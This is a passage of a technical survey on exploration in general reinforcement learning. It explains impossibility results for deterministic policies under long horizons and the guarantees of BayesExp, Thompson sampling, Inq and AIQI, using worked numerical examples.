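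They also find it reasonable that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises expected value under a prior over all computable environments, may stop exploring at some point. They illustrate this with an agent that has far fewer hypotheses and a discount factor of 0.9. As in the earlier example, the left lever always gives a reward of 1/2 and the right lever starts to give a reward of 1 at some unknown step, but now the right lever may never give a reward. The agent's prior assigns a probability of 1/2 to "never" and 1/4 to "from the start", and spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later steps.

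At the start, the right lever is worth pulling once. Trying it and going back to the left lever if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent pulls the right lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will never pay rises to 102/103. Testing it once more at any later step then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with the left lever, so the agent gives up. If the right lever starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will never find out, and from then on it will earn half of what it could have.

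Another response is to question the class of environments. The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance, and its proof depends on worlds in which the eighth press of a button opens heaven for no discernible reason. A designer who excludes such worlds removes the agent's reason to press, and so denies the first premise of the two-door argument. But if the exclusion is wrong, the agent misses any real prize in the excluded worlds and may walk into their traps without hesitation.

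Cohen and colleagues criticize the usual assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse under another kind, but an algorithm that relies on being able to recover can fail completely when it cannot, because the assumption let its designers ignore irreversible failures. Kosoy similarly argues that algorithms with sublinear regret for sufficiently general classes of trap-free environments include a phase of random exploration, so where traps do exist, they eventually enter every one they encounter.

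## Exploration that costs a fixed share of the horizon

An agent can fail to learn even in a world without traps, where it can recover from every mistake. An agent that looks further ahead may have to continue a single experiment for longer before it learns anything. If the necessary length grows in proportion to the agent's age, each experiment takes up a fixed share of its life so far. Lattimore and Hutter showed that this can prevent every deterministic policy from meeting even the lenient standard of weak asymptotic optimality.

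### Why the agent has to explore in bursts

Suppose an agent has two buttons, "up" and "down". Up always gives a reward of 1/2. Down gives 0 until the agent has pressed it n times in a row, and from then on it gives 1. Pressing up before reaching n presses resets the count to zero. An agent that tries down occasionally, one press at a time, gets exactly the same rewards as it would if down always gave 0.

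Many reinforcement learning programs explore this way. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action that looks best and deviates from it at random with a small probability. Suppose that probability is 1/t at step t, and every deviation is a press of down. The agent then presses down infinitely often, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. But the probability that it presses down at both step t and step t + 1 is 1/(t(t+1)), and these probabilities add up to 1, so the expected number of consecutive pairs over the agent's infinite life is only one.

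An agent that deviates at a constant rate would eventually open any lock. But if it deviates at one step in ten, it needs more than 10^20 steps on average to press down 20 times in a row, and it keeps spending a tenth of its steps on deviations. Cohen and colleagues point out that ε-greedy exploration can also miss events that are visible only at rare moments. If something can be observed only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that deviates with probability 1/t at step t will deviate at those steps only once on average, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the rate of deviation declined more slowly, the agent would catch these events but miss still rarer ones.

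So the agent has to commit to a run of unpromising actions, and the discount function determines how long a run is worthwhile. If the agent starts pressing down at step t, it earns nothing for n steps and then 1 at every step, which is worth Γ_(t+n)/Γ_t. Pressing up forever is worth 1/2. The table gives the longest lock worth opening under each of the three discount functions from the first section, for an agent that knows the lock is there.

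| Horizon | γ_t | Longest lock worth opening at t = 10,000 | At t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.99^t | 68 steps | 68 steps |
| Sublinear | e^(−√t)/√t | about 139 steps | about 1,390 steps |
| Linear | 1/(t(t+1)) | 9,999 steps | 999,999 steps |

An agent with γ = 0.99 can ignore any lock longer than 68 steps, because the prize would come too late to make up for the lost rewards. With a linear horizon, an agent of any age has to consider locks that require nearly as many steps as it has already taken.

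One long experiment isn't enough either. Leike describes a family of worlds in which a path to a large reward opens at some step k, different in each world, and takes a whole effective horizon to walk. If the agent tries the path at step 1,000 and finds nothing, it has ruled out the worlds where the path opened before then, but not those where it opens later. So it must try again infinitely often, walking the whole path each time. If it ever gives up, then in one of these worlds it will fall short of the optimum by at least a fixed amount forever.

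### The dilemma under a linear horizon

To turn this into an impossibility proof, Lattimore and Hutter use the discount function γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), for which the remaining weight Γ_t is 1/t. Their proof compares two worlds:

- In world μ, up always pays 1/2 and down always pays 1/4.
- In world ν, the rewards are the same until the agent has pressed down at every step from some step t to step 2t. After that, down pays 1. Runs that begin before a certain step T don't count.

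(The printed definition of ν exchanges the rewards of up and down from step T until the lock opens. With those values an agent could tell the two worlds apart as soon as it reached step T, and the proof would not work. The values above are the ones that the rest of the proof uses.)

Neither world contains a trap. In μ no action has a lasting effect, and in ν the agent can start a run at any time. Starting late in ν doesn't reduce the normalised value of opening the lock, because half of the remaining weight always falls after the run.

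In μ, any deterministic policy either completes infinitely many runs of pressing down, each from some time t to 2t, or completes only finitely many.

If there are infinitely many complete runs, the policy fails in μ. Consider a run from step 1,000 to step 2,000. At step 1,500, the rest of the run still accounts for a quarter of the agent's remaining weight, and every press of down earns 1/4 less than up would, so the gap is at least 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The gap is larger earlier in the run, because more of the run lies ahead, so it is at least 1/16 throughout the 500 steps from 1,000 to 1,500. Those steps are a quarter of the agent's first 2,000, so the average gap over the first 2,000 steps is at least 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64.

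The starting step makes no difference to this calculation. For a run from t to 2t, the gap at any step s between t and 3t/2 satisfies

g_s ≥ 1/4 × (1 − s/(2t + 1)) > 1/16,

and these steps always make up a quarter of the first 2t. The average may fall after a run, but the next run brings it back to at least 1/64, so it never converges to zero. The bound is also generous to the agent. If it explores only from step 1,000 to step 2,000 and presses up at all other times, its average gap at step 2,000 is in fact about 1/16, partly because the gap at earlier steps already includes the coming loss.

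If there is a last complete run, the policy fails in ν. Choose T to be later than the start of that run. The policy then never opens the lock, so it receives the same rewards in ν as in μ and behaves in the same way. Its value never exceeds 1/2. An agent that pressed down from step t onwards would earn 1/4 over the first half of its remaining weight and 1 over the second half, which gives

1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8.

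The gap is thus at least 1/8 from step T onwards, apart from a rounding term that vanishes as t grows. The average gap eventually becomes at least that large too.

Every deterministic policy therefore fails in μ or in one of the versions of ν. The proof holds however the policy computes its actions, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help. A better theory of what the world is likely to contain wouldn't help either, as long as the guarantee has to cover both worlds.

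Lattimore and Hutter proved the theorem only for this discount function. They thought it should extend to any computable discount function whose horizon is at least proportional to t infinitely often, but warned that the proof would probably be messy. Leike reports a general version from Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis: a deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments only if H_t(ε) grows more slowly than t for every ε.

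A very patient agent can satisfy this condition, and the geometric agent with γ = 0.999999 from the first section does. It may need to explore for millions of steps at a stretch, but after a trillion steps, such a stretch is a negligible fraction of its history.

### A policy that succeeds with a bounded horizon

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. The policy uses a fixed list of all these environments. At most steps, it takes the best action for the first environment on the list that agrees with everything the agent has seen. But at each step k, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/k. The burst lasts log k steps, during which the agent chooses between its two actions by tossing a fair coin.

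The agent starts about 14 bursts on average in its first million steps. The expected number of exploring steps is the sum of (log k)/k over those steps, which is close to (ln 1,000,000)²/2, or about 95. Over the first billion steps it is about 215. The share of time the agent spends exploring goes to zero, and so does the share it spends within one effective horizon of a burst, because that horizon has a fixed length. The bursts therefore contribute nothing to the average gap in the limit.

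It is less obvious that so little exploration is enough. Whenever the agent sees something that contradicts its current environment, it moves further down the list. Nothing contradicts the true environment, so the agent can never move past it and must eventually settle on one entry for good. Suppose this entry is wrong, and the plan based on it falls short of the optimum by some fixed amount on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. The probabilities 1/k, added up over those steps alone, have an infinite sum, so with probability 1, infinitely many bursts start at those steps.

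At each such step, following the optimal policy for one effective horizon would produce an observation that contradicts the agent's chosen environment. Otherwise, that policy and the agent's own would have almost the same value. During a burst, the coin may pick exactly the optimal actions. For a horizon of h steps, this has probability roughly 2^(−h), which is tiny but doesn't shrink as the agent ages. Given infinitely many independent tries, one succeeds with probability 1. The agent would then have to drop its chosen environment, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on that environment for good.

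This argument uses the bounded horizon both to keep the loss from the bursts small and to keep the chance of success from shrinking. Lattimore and Hutter note that the bursts are necessary, because without them one could again build worlds like ν in which the agent never opens the lock. They expected the theorem to generalise without much difficulty to horizons that grow more slowly than a multiple of log t.

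The policy does not need its coin tosses to succeed where the deterministic policies failed. Lattimore and Hutter explain that a fixed sequence can replace the tosses, provided that it passes every computable test of randomness. The resulting deterministic policy is still weakly optimal, so the difference from the linear case comes from the horizon.

The policy is impractical. With γ = 0.99, log k doesn't reach the effective horizon of 299 steps until about step 10^130, and even then each burst has only about a 1 in 10^90 chance of picking the right actions throughout. Also, no computer program can find the first environment on the list that agrees with the history. Lattimore and Hutter prove that every computable deterministic policy fails under every discount function, because some computable environment simulates the policy and gives reward only for the action it doesn't choose. For narrower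 classes that a program can list, such as deterministic finite Markov decision processes with rational rewards, their policy can run on a computer with a source of random numbers.

### Exploring only when there is something to learn

Random actions are a wasteful way to explore. BayesExp, an agent that comes from Lattimore's thesis and that Leike analyses, starts a burst of exploration only when it expects to learn enough from it. The agent has a prior over environments, which it updates as observations come in, and a list of thresholds ε_1, ε_2, ε_3, …, which fall slowly towards zero. At each decision it works out how much information it could expect to gain over the next H_t(ε_t) steps by acting only to learn. If the expected gain exceeds ε_t, the agent follows the most informative policy for those H_t(ε_t) steps. Otherwise it takes one step of the policy with the highest expected reward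 under its current beliefs, then checks again. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of several such agents, recommends this rule as a remedy for the Bayesian agent's lack of exploration that avoids ε-greedy deviations.

Unlike Lattimore and Hutter's earlier policy, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in random environments too. The theorem requires that H_t(ε_t)/ε_t grow more slowly than t, roughly because this limits the total time spent exploring. If the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely environments, it needs 10 bits of information to identify the true one, and it can't expect to gain more than that in its whole life. Each burst up to step t has an expected gain of at least ε_t bits, so the agent can expect to start at most 10/ε_t bursts by then. Each burst lasts at most H_t(ε_t) steps, so the agent can expect to spend at most 10 × H_t(ε_t)/ε_t steps exploring.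 If that total grows more slowly than t, exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's life. The same reasoning works for infinitely many environments if the uncertainty in the prior is finite.

For the sublinear discount function e^(−√t)/√t, thresholds of ε_t = t^(−1/4) satisfy the condition. H_t(ε_t)/ε_t is about 22 per cent of t at step 1,000,000 and about 1.4 per cent at step 10^12. Leike points out that suitable thresholds exist whenever the horizon grows more slowly than t, because the designer can make the thresholds fall slowly enough.

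No choice of thresholds works for the linear horizon H_t(ε) = t(1/ε − 1). With ε = 0.05, a single burst of exploration lasts nineteen times as long as the agent has already been running, and lower thresholds make the bursts longer. Limiting how much information the agent seeks reduces the number of bursts but can't make each one short, and with a linear horizon even one long burst is enough to ruin the agent's average performance.

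### Thompson sampling and the escape by chance

In contrast to all these results, one learning guarantee puts no condition at all on the horizon. It belongs to Thompson sampling, the method of acting on randomly drawn beliefs that the section on guarantees mentioned briefly. The version that Leike and colleagues study repeats two moves:

1. Draw one environment at random, each with the probability that the agent currently assigns to it.
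2. Follow the best policy for that environment for H_t(ε_t) steps, where ε_t again falls towards zero.

The agent explores when it happens to draw an environment in which some untried course of action is excellent, so it has no separate exploration mode. It follows that course for a whole effective horizon, which is long enough to complete any sequence of actions needed to reach a reward that matters.

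Leike gives an intuition for why this works by sorting the environments that the agent might draw. In some, the best policy is also close to the best in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others would give more reward than the true environment can. When the agent acts on one of these, it gets less than it expected, and its belief in that environment falls. The difficult ones would give too little reward. Their best policies may never expose the agent to evidence against them, so it may learn nothing from drawing them. But the agent also keeps drawing good environments, since its belief in the true one never falls to zero, and the rewards it then receives are higher than it would expect in the pessimistic environments. This argument is nearly a proof for deterministic environments. In random ones, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, and the published proof uses a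 different, statistical argument.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any discount function and any countable class of environments that contains the true one.

A much simpler random policy for the worlds μ and ν illustrates how this can be true for a linear horizon, although no deterministic policy can achieve even weak optimality there. It works like the coin-tosser in the section on guarantees, but explores where the coin-tosser pulls the bad arm. The nth window runs from step 2^(n−1) to step 2^n, so a million steps contain only about 20 windows. With probability 1/n the agent presses down throughout the nth window, and otherwise it presses up. If down ever starts to give a reward of 1, the agent keeps pressing it.

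In μ, this policy's expected loss tends to zero. At every step from the nth window onwards, the agent explores with probability at most 1/n, and each exploring step loses 1/4. The expected loss is therefore at most 1/(4n), which is 0.0125 around the millionth step.

In ν, the policy eventually opens the lock. Let T be 1,000, so that the 11th window, which starts at step 1,024, is the first that counts. The probability that the lock is still closed at the end of the Nth window is

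10/11 × 11/12 × … × (N − 1)/N = 10/N.

That is 1/2 after about a million steps and 1/4 after about a trillion. It goes to zero very slowly, and the expected gap goes to zero with it, so the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in both worlds. No deterministic policy can achieve this, because a deterministic policy's expected gap in a deterministic world is just its gap, and the theorem shows that in one of the two worlds this gap does not go to zero.

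Like the coin-tosser, the agent has infinitely many bad stretches with probability 1. In μ, each bad stretch is a whole window lost to exploration. These windows become rarer, with an expected 3.6 among the first 20 windows and 0.7 among the next 20, but each one raises the agent's average gap back to at least 1/64, as in the proof for deterministic policies. Almost every possible life of this agent therefore violates weak optimality. Optimality in mean still holds because the bad windows fall at different times in different lives, so only a few lives are in one at any given late step.

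Leike stresses that the impossibility theorem covers only deterministic policies. This restriction matters because the gap measures the agent's expected loss from now on, and its later decisions may still depend on chance. An agent can use this to reduce the gap by committing in stages. It divides the nth window into m equal parts and decides afresh before each part whether to continue, with probability n^(−1/m), or to go back to up for the rest of the window. A complete run still has probability 1/n, so such runs still happen infinitely often in μ and still open the lock in ν. But when n is large, the agent will most likely turn back at the next decision, so even in the middle of a run its gap reflects little more than the rest of the current part. With m = 4, that part carries at most a fifth of the remaining weight. If m increases with n, slowly enough that n^(−1/m) keeps shrinking, the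 gap in μ goes to zero in every life.

By the formal definitions, this agent succeeds completely in both worlds and is even strongly optimal there. It still loses a quarter of a unit at every step of every completed run, like the agent that commits itself in advance. The gap leaves out most of that loss because the agent was likely to stop at each stage. One may reasonably doubt that such an agent has learned to act any better. The example does show that these two worlds cannot rule out weak optimality for policies that use chance. It leaves open whether any such policy can be weakly optimal in every computable environment when the horizon grows linearly.

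Leike and colleagues also left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues later called it weakly optimal, citing that paper, which doesn't prove this. For a linear horizon, the doubling windows suggest that Thompson sampling isn't weakly optimal, since the agent commits to each draw for longer than it has lived so far, without the chance to turn back that the staged policy relies on.

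Thompson sampling can also explore a lot for little gain. Leike and colleagues give the example of a bandit with 101 arms. The first arm gives a reward of, say, 0.999, one of the other hundred gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent with γ = 0.99 that maximises its expected value will stay with the first arm, because finding the best one would gain it only 0.001 per step. Thompson sampling always draws an environment in which one of the untried arms is the best, and on average it tries about half of them before it finds the right one. However, it tests only courses of action that would be best in some environment it still considers possible, whereas BayesExp investigates anything from which it can learn enough, including facts that don't affect reward.

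Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal either, even with geometric discounting. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1/2 per step, or go two steps without reward to check for a better one. If the better reward doesn't exist, the optimal action after the first step is to turn back, but an agent that has sampled an environment containing the reward takes the second step. Its value at that point is below the optimal value by at least (γ − γ²)/2, or about 0.005 for γ = 0.99, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. Inq, a later agent, bases its exploration on the expected information gain from exploratory bursts of various lengths. It is strongly optimal with a bounded horizon, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) tentatively conjectures that no agent is strongly optimal in all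 computable environments when the horizon is unbounded.

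## Consequences too distant to have been observed

At step t, an agent has observed only t steps of its world. With the linear-horizon weights 1/(t(t+1)), half of the remaining weight falls on rewards more than t steps ahead, a longer span than the agent has observed so far. After a million steps, it has to judge its actions by effects that may take another million steps to appear, and further experience never improves its position. An agent of the same age with γ = 0.99 has run for more than 3,000 of its effective horizons, so it has observed the effects of many actions over the whole period that matters to it.

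Distant consequences are less of a problem if fixed laws govern how each step leads to the next, because an agent that knows those laws can apply them repeatedly to predict any distance ahead. But if the laws can change with time or depend on the whole history, no finite record rules out a change just after the record ends.

### Chaining short-range laws

Take a Markov decision process whose probabilities never change. The agent only has to learn what each action does in each state, but small errors in what it learns add up. Let η be the largest error in its one-step predictions, meaning the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of next states. Imagine the true process and the predicted one running side by side, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. They part ways with probability at most η at each step, so after k steps they have parted with probability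 at most kη. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward k steps ahead is off by at most kη too. Weighting these errors by the discount gives

(1 − γ) × (γη + 2γ²η + 3γ³η + …) = ηγ/(1 − γ).

Leike and colleagues use a general form of the same principle. A policy's values in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability the two environments give to any set of futures under that policy.

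Under this bound, predicting the value to within 0.1 requires an η of about 0.001 for γ = 0.99 and about 0.0001 for γ = 0.999. Because the error in an estimated probability shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, an agent that looks ten times as far ahead needs about a hundred times as many observations of each action in each state.

Errors build up over long horizons only in worlds where events have long-lasting effects, and some of these worlds come close to the worst case that the bound describes. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks permanently, with probability 0.001 per step. An agent that assumes the machine never breaks overestimates its value by 0.09 if γ = 0.99 and by 0.50 if γ = 0.999. But if a broken machine has an even chance of restarting at each step, it is out of order less than 0.2 per cent of the time, and the overestimate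 stays below 0.002 at every horizon.

The worst-case error is much larger with a linear horizon. The weight beyond a delay of k steps is t/(t + k), so the same calculation, with the probability of parting capped at 1, bounds the error by roughly ηt × ln(1 + 1/(ηt)). Keeping this bound below 0.1 requires an η of about 1/(36t), which is 0.000003 at step 10,000. Even after spending all 10,000 steps estimating a single probability near 1/2, the agent would typically be off by 0.005. By step 1,000,000 its typical error would be ten times smaller, but the permitted η would be a hundred times smaller. An agent that can choose from a list of exact laws is better placed, because it may eventually settle on the right one.

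### When the world can change unnoticed

Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Unlike their result for the linear horizon, this one also applies to short-sighted agents.

The proof again uses two buttons. In the first world, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. Call a run of down presses "long" if it takes up at least a quarter of the weight that remains when it starts. This requires 29 presses with γ = 0.99, and about a third of the agent's age with the linear horizon. An agent about to begin a long run gets no reward during it and at most 1/2 per step afterwards, so its value is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the optimum. If the policy made infinitely many long runs, its gap could not converge to zero. A strongly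 optimal policy therefore has a step T from which it never starts another long run.

The second world is the same as the first until step T. After that, completing a long run unlocks a reward of 1 for down, which lasts as long as the agent keeps pressing it. As in the proof for the linear horizon, the policy never encounters the difference, so its value stays at or below 1/2. At every step from T on, an agent that pressed down from then on would get a value of at least 3/4, so the gap is always at least 1/4.

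Before step T, the agent may have tested long runs thousands of times and correctly concluded that they bring no benefit. Its record doesn't show the change at T, because only another long run could reveal it. Weak optimality lets an agent keep checking at longer and longer intervals, but strong optimality rules out even these checks for a deterministic agent.

The result assumes a computable discount function because that function determines how long a run must be to count as long in the second world. If that length were uncomputable, the second world might be uncomputable too, and so might not belong to the class. Lattimore and Hutter think some uncomputable discount functions probably do allow strong optimality, but expect them to be pathological.

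### What an agent learns about its own course

A Bayesian agent can learn something about the very distant future. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 at every step until it stops, if it ever does. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the lever never stopping and 1/(2k(k+1)) to its stopping for good at step k. If the lever has not stopped after t steps, the probability that it ever will is 1/(t + 2), or 0.1 per cent after 998 steps.

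That figure covers all future steps, including those a trillion steps away, from which the agent has no data. The agent's confidence comes from its prior. Infinitely many stopping times share a total probability of 1/2, so the probability left for late ones must shrink towards zero. If the lever stops at step 10,000, the agent will be confidently wrong just before then, but only once.

Leike and colleagues prove a general version for any policy and any countable class of environments that contains the true one. They measure the distance between the agent's combined prediction of the whole infinite future and the prediction of each environment it still believes in, then average these distances, weighted by the agent's belief in each environment. The expected average goes to zero. Because the agent's belief in the true environment does not fade to zero, the agent's predictions also approach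 the true ones.

This holds only for the course of action that the agent itself follows. An agent that has given up on a lever can predict its own rewards perfectly, forever, and still have no idea that the lever has started to pay. What it learns about another course depends on how likely it is to take it. If, at every point, the agent has a probability of at least p of following the other course to the end, then

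error about the other course ≤ (error about its own course)/p.

This inequality explains why Thompson sampling, which acts on randomly drawn environments, needs no limit on its horizon to be optimal in mean. To follow the best policy for a given environment over a full effective horizon, the agent only has to draw that environment twice in a row. If its belief in the environment stays above 0.1, p is at least 0.01, however long the horizon is. Two draws are enough because the agent commits to each one for a whole horizon, but this commitment also prevents it from being strongly optimal.

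### Inq's expeditions

Inq, the agent introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoids such commitments. It considers "expeditions" of every length. An m-step expedition is the plan for the next m steps from which the agent expects to learn the most, where learning means a change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. At each step, Inq takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with a probability equal to the smaller of two numbers:

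- the expedition's expected information gain, multiplied by a constant that the designer chooses
- 1/(m²(m+1)).

The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. The second number is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. At any step there are up to m expeditions of length m, one for each of the last m starting times. Their combined probability is at most 1/(m(m+1)), and these bounds sum to 1 over all m.

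Inq has to consider expeditions that began earlier, since otherwise it could never complete one. But it makes a new random draw at every step, so completing an m-step expedition takes m separate decisions to continue. If Inq committed to long expeditions in advance, its value would drop sharply infinitely often.

Long expeditions are therefore extremely rare. A two-step expedition has a cap of 1/12, so Inq completes a given one with probability at most 1/144. For ten steps the cap is 1/1,100, and the probability is at most 1,100^(−10), or about 4 × 10^(−31). For the 299 steps of the effective horizon at γ = 0.99, the bound is about 10^(−2,221). These figures cover only the draws for that particular expedition, and Inq may also take the same actions because they look best for reward or belong to another expedition.

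Even such small probabilities are enough in the limit. As with BayesExp, the agent's prior must leave only a finite amount of information to gain. If ten-step expeditions kept offering some fixed amount of information, Inq would complete infinitely many of them and gain more information than the prior leaves available. So the expected gain from even the most informative ten-step expedition must go to zero, and Inq's predictions about every ten-step plan become accurate. The same argument works for any fixed length. With a bounded horizon, some fixed length covers nearly all the weight at every age, so Inq learns to choose well. Its probability of exploring also goes to zero as less remains to be learned. Inq is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones.

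The proof allows this to take a very long time. If the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely environments, measures information in bits and has the designer's constant set to 1, the bound permits about 3 × 10^38 steps at which a ten-step expedition still offers at least 1/1,100 of a bit. Real performance may be far better. In simulations where the agent had to find a reward-dispensing cell, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid, and better than Thompson sampling on a 20 × 20 grid. But these agents planned only six steps ahead, so the experiment is weak evidence about long horizons.

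The argument breaks down when the horizon grows. Inq's error about the next k steps goes to zero for every fixed k, but a far-sighted agent needs a larger k as it ages. For example, suppose the error at step t about the next k steps is k/(k + t). For k = 299, the error is below 0.0003 by step 1,000,000. If k instead grows with age, so that k = t, the error is always 1/2. Inq's designers therefore suspect that it would not be strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon, and they ask whether a modified version could be. These questions still appear to be open, as does their broader conjecture about all agents. The 2026 guarantee for a new kind of agent also requires a bounded horizon.

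### An agent that predicts its own returns

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that has no model of its environment. It predicts only its own return, the discounted reward over the next H steps, for each action it could take now. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability it picks an action at random.

An agent observes its H-step return only after H steps, so its most recent examples are always incomplete. AIQI handles this with separate predictors that take turns predicting the return. Each predictor's turns are far enough apart that the agent has observed the last return it predicted before its next turn.

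For any ε > 0, Kim and Lee show how to set up AIQI so that, with probability 1, its gap eventually stays at or arbitrarily close to ε or below. This is strong optimality with a tolerance, which leaves room for a constant rate of random actions. The settings that suffice for ε = 0.1 show how much more a patient agent needs:

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate of random actions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
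| Steps covered by each predicted return | 917 | 11,508 |
| Number of separate predictors | 1,307 | 15,419 |

The random actions ensure that AIQI has some chance of following any other course. With γ = 0.99 and two possible actions, the courses in the proof are up to 391 steps long, and AIQI picks each required action with probability at least 0.00005. The probability p of following such a course is at least about 10^(−1,682). This bound doesn't change as AIQI ages, so the error about AIQI's own course eventually becomes small enough even after division by p. If the horizon grew without limit, the courses would have to get longer, and their probabilities would have no fixed positive lower bound.

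Kim and Lee extend the theorem beyond geometric discounting, but only to discount functions for which the ratio γ_(t+1)/γ_t eventually stays below some number less than 1. This condition implies a bounded horizon, so it excludes the linear-horizon function, whose ratio t/(t + 2) approaches 1, and the sublinear-horizon function e^(−√t)/√t.

The theorem also assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the predictors give nonzero prior probability to the correct rule for AIQI's returns. That rule depends on how AIQI acts, which depends on the predictors. One way to meet this condition is to use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it.

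Kim and Lee cite Lattimore and Hutter as showing that no deterministic policy can achieve a tolerance below 1/4. The two-button proof establishes this only for tolerances below 1/8, because a policy that never stops making long runs might lose no more than 1/8 in the first world.

AIQI can also fail when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a task comes in rounds of ten steps. Pressing A at all ten steps earns 1 at the end, starting with A but then deviating earns nothing, and starting with any other button earns 0.2. When a previous controller started with A, it went on to press A at all ten steps only one time in ten. AIQI correctly learns that starting with A has earned 0.1 on average, so it prefers the certain 0.2. But that average depends on the previous controller's later choices, and an agent that always pressed A would earn 1. Kim and Lee use a construction of this kind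 to prove that AIQI is not self-optimising, which would require it to do well after any history.

### Looking further ahead as data accumulate

Another approach is to let the planning horizon grow only as fast as the data can support. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, study an agent that aims for a high average reward over its whole life and uses discounting only as a planning tool. Its discount factor γ rises towards 1 so that its planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows in proportion to t^(1/5), where t is the number of steps taken. Leaving constants aside, it plans 10 steps ahead at step 100,000 and 100 steps ahead at step 10^10. By then it has lived for a hundred million times its planning horizon, whereas an agent whose horizon grows linearly has only ever lived for a fraction of its own.

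The agent sorts histories into a finite number of situations and keeps a table of each action's estimated value in each situation. It adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so it keeps testing them until it has enough evidence. It needs no model of the environment, which may be far too complex to represent.

Dong and colleagues compare the agent with policies whose quality becomes visible within a limited time. They define a policy's averaging time as the smallest τ such that, from any history and for any T, its expected average reward over the next T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average. For example, a policy that alternates between 500 steps with no reward and 500 steps with a reward of 1 each has a long-run average of 1/2. Over the 500 steps with no reward, it collects 250 less than that average would give. The gap is never larger than this, so the policy's averaging time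 is 250.

Suppose for now that the table loses no relevant information, because histories in the same situation always have the same optimal action values. With S situations and A actions, the agent's regret over T steps against all policies with an averaging time of at most τ is then of order

(√(SA) + τ) × T^(4/5) + SA × T^(1/5) + τ^5,

apart from logarithmic factors. For large T, the agent comes within about ε per step of every policy with an averaging time of up to ε × T^(1/5). With ε = 0.1, and again ignoring constants, this covers averaging times up to 10 after 10^10 steps and up to 100 after 10^15 steps. Competing with policies that take ten times as long to evaluate therefore takes a hundred thousand times as much experience.

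A simulated service station shows what such an agent can learn. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service costs nothing but has a 50% chance of finishing at each step, while fast service always takes one step and costs $0.50. The number of new customers depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, so the station has to be fast many times in a row before its reputation recovers. The best policy is to always provide fast service, which earns $0.50 per step. One simple agent treats the arrival rate as fixed and never tries fast service. Another tries it occasionally, but too rarely to improve the station's reputation, and also stays with slow service. Over 200 simulations, the agent with the growing horizon learned to do better than constant slow service.

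In practice the table will lose some information. Dong and colleagues measure this loss by the largest difference in optimal action values between histories that the agent treats as the same situation. If this difference is at most Δ for all sufficiently long planning horizons, the agent's eventual loss per step is at most 4Δ. Earlier analyses of related methods gave bounds proportional to Δ times a measure of averaging time, so the bounds grew with the horizon, much like the error from chaining imperfect predictions. With Δ = 0.01 and an averaging time of 1,000, a bound of that form is about 10 per step, which is uninformative when rewards never exceed 1, while the new bound is 0.04.

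The guarantee still depends on the agent being able to recover from mistakes. If a policy's long-run average reward is 1 from the start but 0 after the agent falls into a pit, no finite τ satisfies the definition for every history. The policy's averaging time is therefore infinite, and so is the bound on regret against it.

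## When a longer horizon makes learning easier

A longer horizon can also help an agent learn, because the agent loses proportionally less by experimenting. An agent that needs 5,000 steps to find out how its world works gives up nearly everything it cares about with a horizon of 100 steps, but only about half a per cent with a horizon of a million.

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter turned this observation into a theorem about finite-state Markov decision processes that are ergodic, which here means that some policy visits every state infinitely often. The agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected value under its prior over a finite or countable list of such processes. If the effective horizon grows without bound, this policy is self-optimising, meaning that its gap goes to zero with probability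 1, whatever actions came before. The agent doesn't need to randomise or follow a special rule for exploring, because it experiments whenever it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up.

### Why experiments become affordable

Hutter's proof starts with a much cruder policy. At time t it ignores all earlier history and acts at random for a fixed number of steps. It uses those steps to estimate the probability of each transition, and from then on it follows the best policy for those estimates.

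Random actions eventually reach every state of an ergodic process. With S states, A actions and a smallest nonzero transition probability p, they reach any given state within S − 1 steps with probability at least (p/A)^(S−1). For ten states, two actions and p = 1/2, this bound is 1 in 262,144, so the exploration might take millions of steps rather than 5,000. But the number of steps depends only on the process and the accuracy required, not on the agent's age or horizon.

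An agent that explores loses at most the share of the remaining weight that falls on the exploration steps. For 5,000 steps, this share is 1 − Γ_(t+5,000)/Γ_t. The table gives it for the three discount functions from the first section.

| Horizon | γ_t | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 | t = 10^8 | t = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
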